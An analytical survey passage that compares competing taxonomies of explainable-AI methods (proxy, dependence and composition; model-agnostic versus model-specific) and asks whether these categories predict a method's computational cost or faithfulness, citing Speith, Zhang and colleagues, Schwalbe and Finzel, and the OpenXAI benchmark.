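Whether any method counts as differentiable composition depends on whether the label describes the procedure for building the model or the finished model. Schwalbe and Finzel describe semantic bottleneck networks, which keep the lower part of a trained network, add a layer whose units each stand for a named concept, and train new layers above it. This procedure suits many differentiable networks, but it produces a special architecture. Li and colleagues label methods by the finished model. They give the model type for self-interpretable models as "Specific (Self-Interpretable)",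 which is circular because it requires only that the model already explain itself.

The same problem affects simpler schemes. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) sorts methods by stage (intrinsic or post-hoc), type (model-specific or model-agnostic) and scope, and calls the three dimensions orthogonal. But by the paper's definitions, an intrinsic explanation can't be model-agnostic, because it is part of the model's own computation. The paper adds that most methods in the field are post-hoc, model-specific and local, though this clustering could reflect what researchers find useful rather than a dependence between the dimensions.

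### Methods in the wrong rows

Several methods don't match the labels of their rows:

- BETA learns small sets of rules that each describe a black box in one region of its inputs. Li and colleagues call it model-agnostic in the text, but its row is specific to convolutional networks.
- GraphLIME is in the row for graph networks, under dependence, although LIME is a proxy.
- RISE covers random parts of an image and combines the resulting outputs. It fits no second model, but it shares LIME's row, under proxy. Zhang and colleagues group it with occlusion.
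- Ruth Fong and Andrea Vedaldi's method for finding masks is in a model-agnostic row. Schwalbe and Finzel call it model-specific because it uses backpropagation to find the mask.
- A method by Hila Chefer and colleagues appears twice, once among methods for differentiable models and once among methods for transformers.

ProtoPNet is listed as a proxy, although it explains through its own components, and the closed-form factorization of image generators is listed under dependence.

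Li and colleagues warn in the caption that a row may hold algorithms that explain different types of models or relate to them differently. This caveat covers most of these cases, so they aren't exactly errors. But it also means the table classifies groups of methods, and someone who looks up BETA there will get the wrong model type.

Moving these methods to better cells wouldn't fill any of the three gaps, but it could create a fourth, in the cell for differentiable proxies. The methods in that cell come from two rows, TCAV and prototypes. TCAV is closer to a dependence method because it relies on the target's slopes. The prototype row names only ProtoPNet and ABELE, and ABELE explains black boxes. Moving these methods would leave the cell without a named method, although one could exist. For example, the plane 5·x1 + 2·x2 − 2 is a second model with the same value and slopes as f at (1, 1),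 and building it by matching f's slopes requires gradients.

### One method, several labels

Classifications differ even more between surveys. Speith reviewed eleven papers from 2019 to 2021 and found four approaches to building a taxonomy.

Some researchers sort methods by how they work. Wojciech Samek and Klaus-Robert Müller (2019) distinguish methods that perturb inputs, methods that use the model's structure and methods that combine other explanations. Others, such as John McDermid and colleagues (2021), sort methods by what they produce, which may be feature scores, a surrogate model or examples. A conceptual approach uses several separate dimensions, such as stage and scope. Sokol and Flach propose more than 30 of these, enough to describe a method thoroughly but too many to give a good overview.

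The remaining approach mixes these criteria. It usually divides methods by stage and model type, then sorts them into explanation by simplification, feature relevance, visual explanation and local explanation. Speith is most critical of this approach because the four classes look mutually exclusive but aren't. LIME arguably belongs to all four, since it fits a simpler model, scores features, can display the scores as a picture and explains one prediction at a time.

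The table compares some of the classifications Speith collected with those of Li and colleagues.

| Method | Samek and Müller | McDermid and colleagues | Other papers in the review | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Surrogate | Feature importance, by perturbation | Surrogate; simplification | Proxy |
| Integrated gradients | Local perturbation | Feature importance, by gradients | Feature relevance | Dependence |
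| DeepLIFT | Use of structure | Feature importance, by perturbation | Feature relevance | Dependence |
| TCAV | Meta-explanation | Not classified | Concept model | Proxy |

Some of the differences are only in vocabulary. "Surrogate" and "simplification" mean the same thing here, so LIME has fewer distinct labels than it seems to.

Authors disagree about how to classify integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. Samek and Müller class integrated gradients as a perturbation method and DeepLIFT as a method that uses the model's structure, while McDermid and colleagues class DeepLIFT as a perturbation method and integrated gradients as a gradient method. Both choices are defensible because each method does two things, and a scheme with exclusive classes forces authors to pick one. Integrated gradients computes gradients at altered inputs, and DeepLIFT compares the input with a baseline by passing differences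 back through the layers.

Speith's review also suggests why proxy and dependence are hard to separate. He treats a surrogate as a result rather than a way of working, because analysts can build one by perturbing inputs or by using the model's structure. Since "dependence" describes an operation and "proxy" describes a product, LIME fits both labels because it uses that operation to build a surrogate. Li and colleagues have to give one label priority, and they choose proxy for LIME but dependence for GraphLIME.

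Speith proposes a combined taxonomy in which functioning and result are separate dimensions and a method can have several values on each. Integrated gradients could then count as both perturbation and use of structure. This removes most of the forced choices but makes the labels less informative. For instance, Speith puts both TCAV and counterfactual explanations under feature relevance, then has to suggest subcategories because TCAV scores concepts that people choose, while counterfactuals change the inputs. He also proposes a searchable database of methods and a set of questions that lead people to a suitable one.

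### Rival schemes

Arya and colleagues had already built a scheme from such questions, and they illustrate it with a bank. A loan officer who wants to check a recommendation gets methods that find similar applicants. A refused applicant gets a method that shows which features would have to change, and an executive who wants an overview gets a readable surrogate of the whole model.

Their tree puts LIME in the same class as gradient maps because both score features for one prediction. It reserves "surrogate" for models that imitate the target globally. This grouping fits the finding that local proxies and gradient methods can return identical scores. The tree doesn't show what access a method needs, which the bank's engineers would also have to know, but the toolkit's software does separate black-box from white-box methods. One of its white-box methods, ProfWeight, trains a simple surrogate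 with help from the original network, so a proxy isn't always model-agnostic.

Schwalbe and Finzel merged the categories of more than 50 surveys. They distinguish models that people can read from the start, models with some readable parts, models that output an explanation along with the prediction, and post-hoc methods. These classes divide up Li and colleagues' composition category, which covers very different models. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) similarly separates concept bottlenecks, which are deliberately designed to be explainable, from inherently interpretable models. But Schwalbe and Finzel put ProtoPNet among the models that output an explanation along with the prediction, although its decisions depend on its prototypes. Their classes therefore don't show whether the explanation affects the decision.

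They also drop the distinction between proxy and dependence. They say every post-hoc method uses a helper model, which imitates either the target's behaviour or one aspect of it, such as the importance of its inputs. Because these two kinds are often hard to tell apart, they call both proxies. This avoids arguments over LIME, but it puts a gradient in the same class as a decision tree that can replace the bank's network.

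They sort methods by access into three classes (model-agnostic, model-specific and hybrid), which they equate with the pedagogical, decompositional and eclectic classes of the 1990s. They also repeat an old confusion by calling Thrun's validity interval analysis model-agnostic, although it needs the network's weights.

Stricter definitions might seem to be the answer. Barbiero, Fioravanti and colleagues (2023), in *Categorical Foundation of Explainable AI*, use category theory, a branch of mathematics that describes how processes combine, to define an explainer by what goes into it. A model-agnostic explainer receives the target's inputs X and outputs Y. A model-specific one also receives its parameters P:

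model-agnostic: X′ = Y × X

model-specific: X′ = Y × X × P

This is a much clearer test than asking whether a method "looks inside" the model. Validity interval analysis doesn't qualify as model-agnostic under it, since the weights are part of P. But the test doesn't sort methods by relation, because LIME and occlusion both receive only X and Y. It also doesn't distinguish an analyst who can submit new inputs, which LIME requires, from one who only has a record of past decisions.

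Barbiero and colleagues define a post-hoc explainer as one that receives Y × X × P, the same input that a model-specific explainer receives. Taken literally, this makes every post-hoc method model-specific, yet they list LIME as both post-hoc and model-agnostic. We can fix the definition by allowing a post-hoc explainer to ignore P.

The formal definitions did not prevent misclassification either. Barbiero and colleagues list a method by Amirata Ghorbani and colleagues as model-agnostic, but Schwalbe and Finzel explain that it clusters examples in the network's internal space, which requires access to activations. Barbiero's group also counts concept embedding models, which he helped develop, as post-hoc, although these models learn their concepts during training. Three years later, *Position* (2026), which calls for more work on the field's foundations, still notes a lack of formal definitions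 of explainability. Its survey of conference papers counts a paper as studying explainability if the paper claims to.

### Sorting by technique and object

Zhang and colleagues classify methods by technique and by whether the method attributes the model's behavior to input features, training examples or components of the model. The table below gives a few of their examples.

| Technique | Features | Training data | Components |
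|---|---|---|---|
| Direct perturbation | Occlusion | Leaving out one example and retraining | Activation patching |
| Shapley values | SHAP | Data Shapley | Neuron Shapley |
| First-order gradients | SmoothGrad | GradDot | Attribution patching |
| Second-order gradients | Integrated Hessians | Influence functions | None |
| Linear approximation | LIME | Datamodels | COAR |

Their full table has eight kinds of technique and three objects, and 21 of the 24 combinations have at least one method. These two dimensions are closer to orthogonal than model type and relation are. The empty cells are also more promising research directions. Zhang and colleagues suggest applying second-order gradients to components, which no definition rules out. If a program computes f as the product of a = x1 and b = 3 + 2·x2, the second derivative with respect to a and b is 1. This nonzero value shows that the two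 components interact, which neither component's slope shows by itself.

The scheme loses information about what access to the model a method needs. Zhang and colleagues argue that the division into model-agnostic and model-specific can't cover all three objects, because a method that studies components always needs access to them. That is true, but someone who can only query a vendor's model still needs to know which methods are available. Zhang and colleagues also concede that some methods, including sparse autoencoders and nonlinear surrogates, don't fit any of their techniques, so the scheme leaves out many proxies.

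Recent taxonomies for language models vary even more. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) uses nearly the same three objects as Zhang and colleagues: the text a model receives, the knowledge inside it and its training samples. Kancharla lists attention-based, gradient-based, feature attribution and example-based methods, and says that the categories aren't strictly separated. The categories overlap because most gradient-based methods are also feature attribution methods.

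Palikhe and colleagues sort methods by the kind of transformer they explain, and feature attribution appears under all three kinds. This helps readers who have already chosen a model, but it separates methods that work the same way. They also distinguish post-hoc explanations from those that arise at prompt time, such as a chain of thought, which is a useful distinction that older schemes lack. The developer neither adds a prompt-time explanation to a finished answer nor necessarily builds it into the model.

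Comparing their survey with an earlier version shows how stable such labels are. In June 2025, Palikhe and colleagues classified 24 methods, 23 of which were also in the September table. Two of the 23 changed from local to global: ACDC, which searches for the circuit behind a behaviour, and a method that masks attention heads. ACDC is hard to label because it finds a circuit for one task, which is more than a single prediction but much less than the whole model. The June table also recorded whether each method needs internal or external access, a useful column that the September table dropped.

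### Do the categories predict cost?

Even if people can't sort methods consistently, the categories might still be useful as a rough guide to how much computation a method needs or how faithful its explanations are. The table shows roughly how much computation one explanation takes for a model with 20 input features.

| Method | Model type | Relation | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Differentiable | Dependence | 1 forward and 1 backward pass |
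| Occlusion | Model-agnostic | Dependence | 21 runs |
| Shapley values, by enumeration | Model-agnostic | Dependence | 1,048,576 runs |
| LIME with 5,000 altered copies | Model-agnostic | Proxy | 5,000 runs |
| Small decision tree that makes the decision | Specific | Composition | 1 run |

The post-hoc methods here that use the least and the most compute are both dependence methods, so relation is a poor guide to how much compute a method needs. Model type is a better guide, because access to gradients often replaces many runs with a few. The same applies inside a network. Patching 10,000 components one at a time takes 10,000 runs in addition to the clean and corrupted ones, but attribution patching estimates all the effects with two forward passes and one backward pass.

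Second-order gradient methods can require a lot of compute because they can involve enormous matrices. Still, Zhang and colleagues cite work that extended gradient-based data attribution to language models with up to 52 billion parameters, where retraining without each example would be infeasible.

The figures also leave out work done before the explanation. The bank has to train the small tree and may lose accuracy by using it. A global proxy needs many queries at first, but can then explain any number of decisions with almost no further computation. LIME needs new queries for each applicant, although it relates to the model in the same way as the global proxy.

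### Do they predict faithfulness?

Speith considers adding fidelity as another dimension. He writes that unfaithful explanations are mostly a problem with model-agnostic methods, and that model-specific ones do better because they use the model's internals. The evidence doesn't support this as a general rule, since guided backpropagation uses a network's internals, yet randomizing the weights barely changes its maps.

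*OpenXAI* (2022) compares six attribution methods across categories, using the first 1,000 test cases of each dataset. One of its tests alters the features that an explanation ranks highest and measures how much the prediction changes. On average across all datasets and models, the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME were the most faithful. The gradient and SmoothGrad are dependence methods that need gradients, while LIME is a proxy that doesn't. Integrated gradients is also a dependence method that needs gradients, but it did worse.

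But it did best on stability, with average log scores of 1.95 and 1.86 (lower is better) on two measures of how much an explanation changes relative to changes in the input or output. Methods that share both labels can therefore have different strengths.

The three most faithful methods are the same ones that Bilodeau and colleagues found could beat random guessing on simple tabular data, probably because both tests measure what happens when an input changes near the case being explained. A third test in *OpenXAI* compares explanations of logistic regressions with the models' coefficients, which it treats as the correct answer. LIME often came close to the gradient methods on this test. But coefficients are slopes, so the gradient is right by construction, while a method that reports each input's contribution could score badly even if it described the model exactly.

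*AttributionLab* (2023) tests explanation methods in artificial settings designed to have a known ground truth, and the methods still produce visibly different maps.

Part of the apparent difference between methods comes from where researchers apply them. Grad-CAM usually scores cells in a late layer, while gradient maps score the pixels of the input. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022) compares methods fairly by applying them at the same layers, and finds that the gap between them narrows considerably. It also restricts which parts of an image can affect the classification, so that any score outside those parts must be wrong. This test can't show whether the scores inside those parts are right.

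Composition is the hardest relation to benchmark. LIME and SmoothGrad can explain the same network, so a difference in their scores comes from the methods. A concept bottleneck's explanation comes only with its own model, so comparing it with LIME on an ordinary network would mix the effect of the explanation with the effect of the model. Running LIME on the bottleneck model itself would avoid this, but if that model's last layer is linear, its built-in explanation of that layer is exact, and the test would only measure how closely LIME reproduces it.
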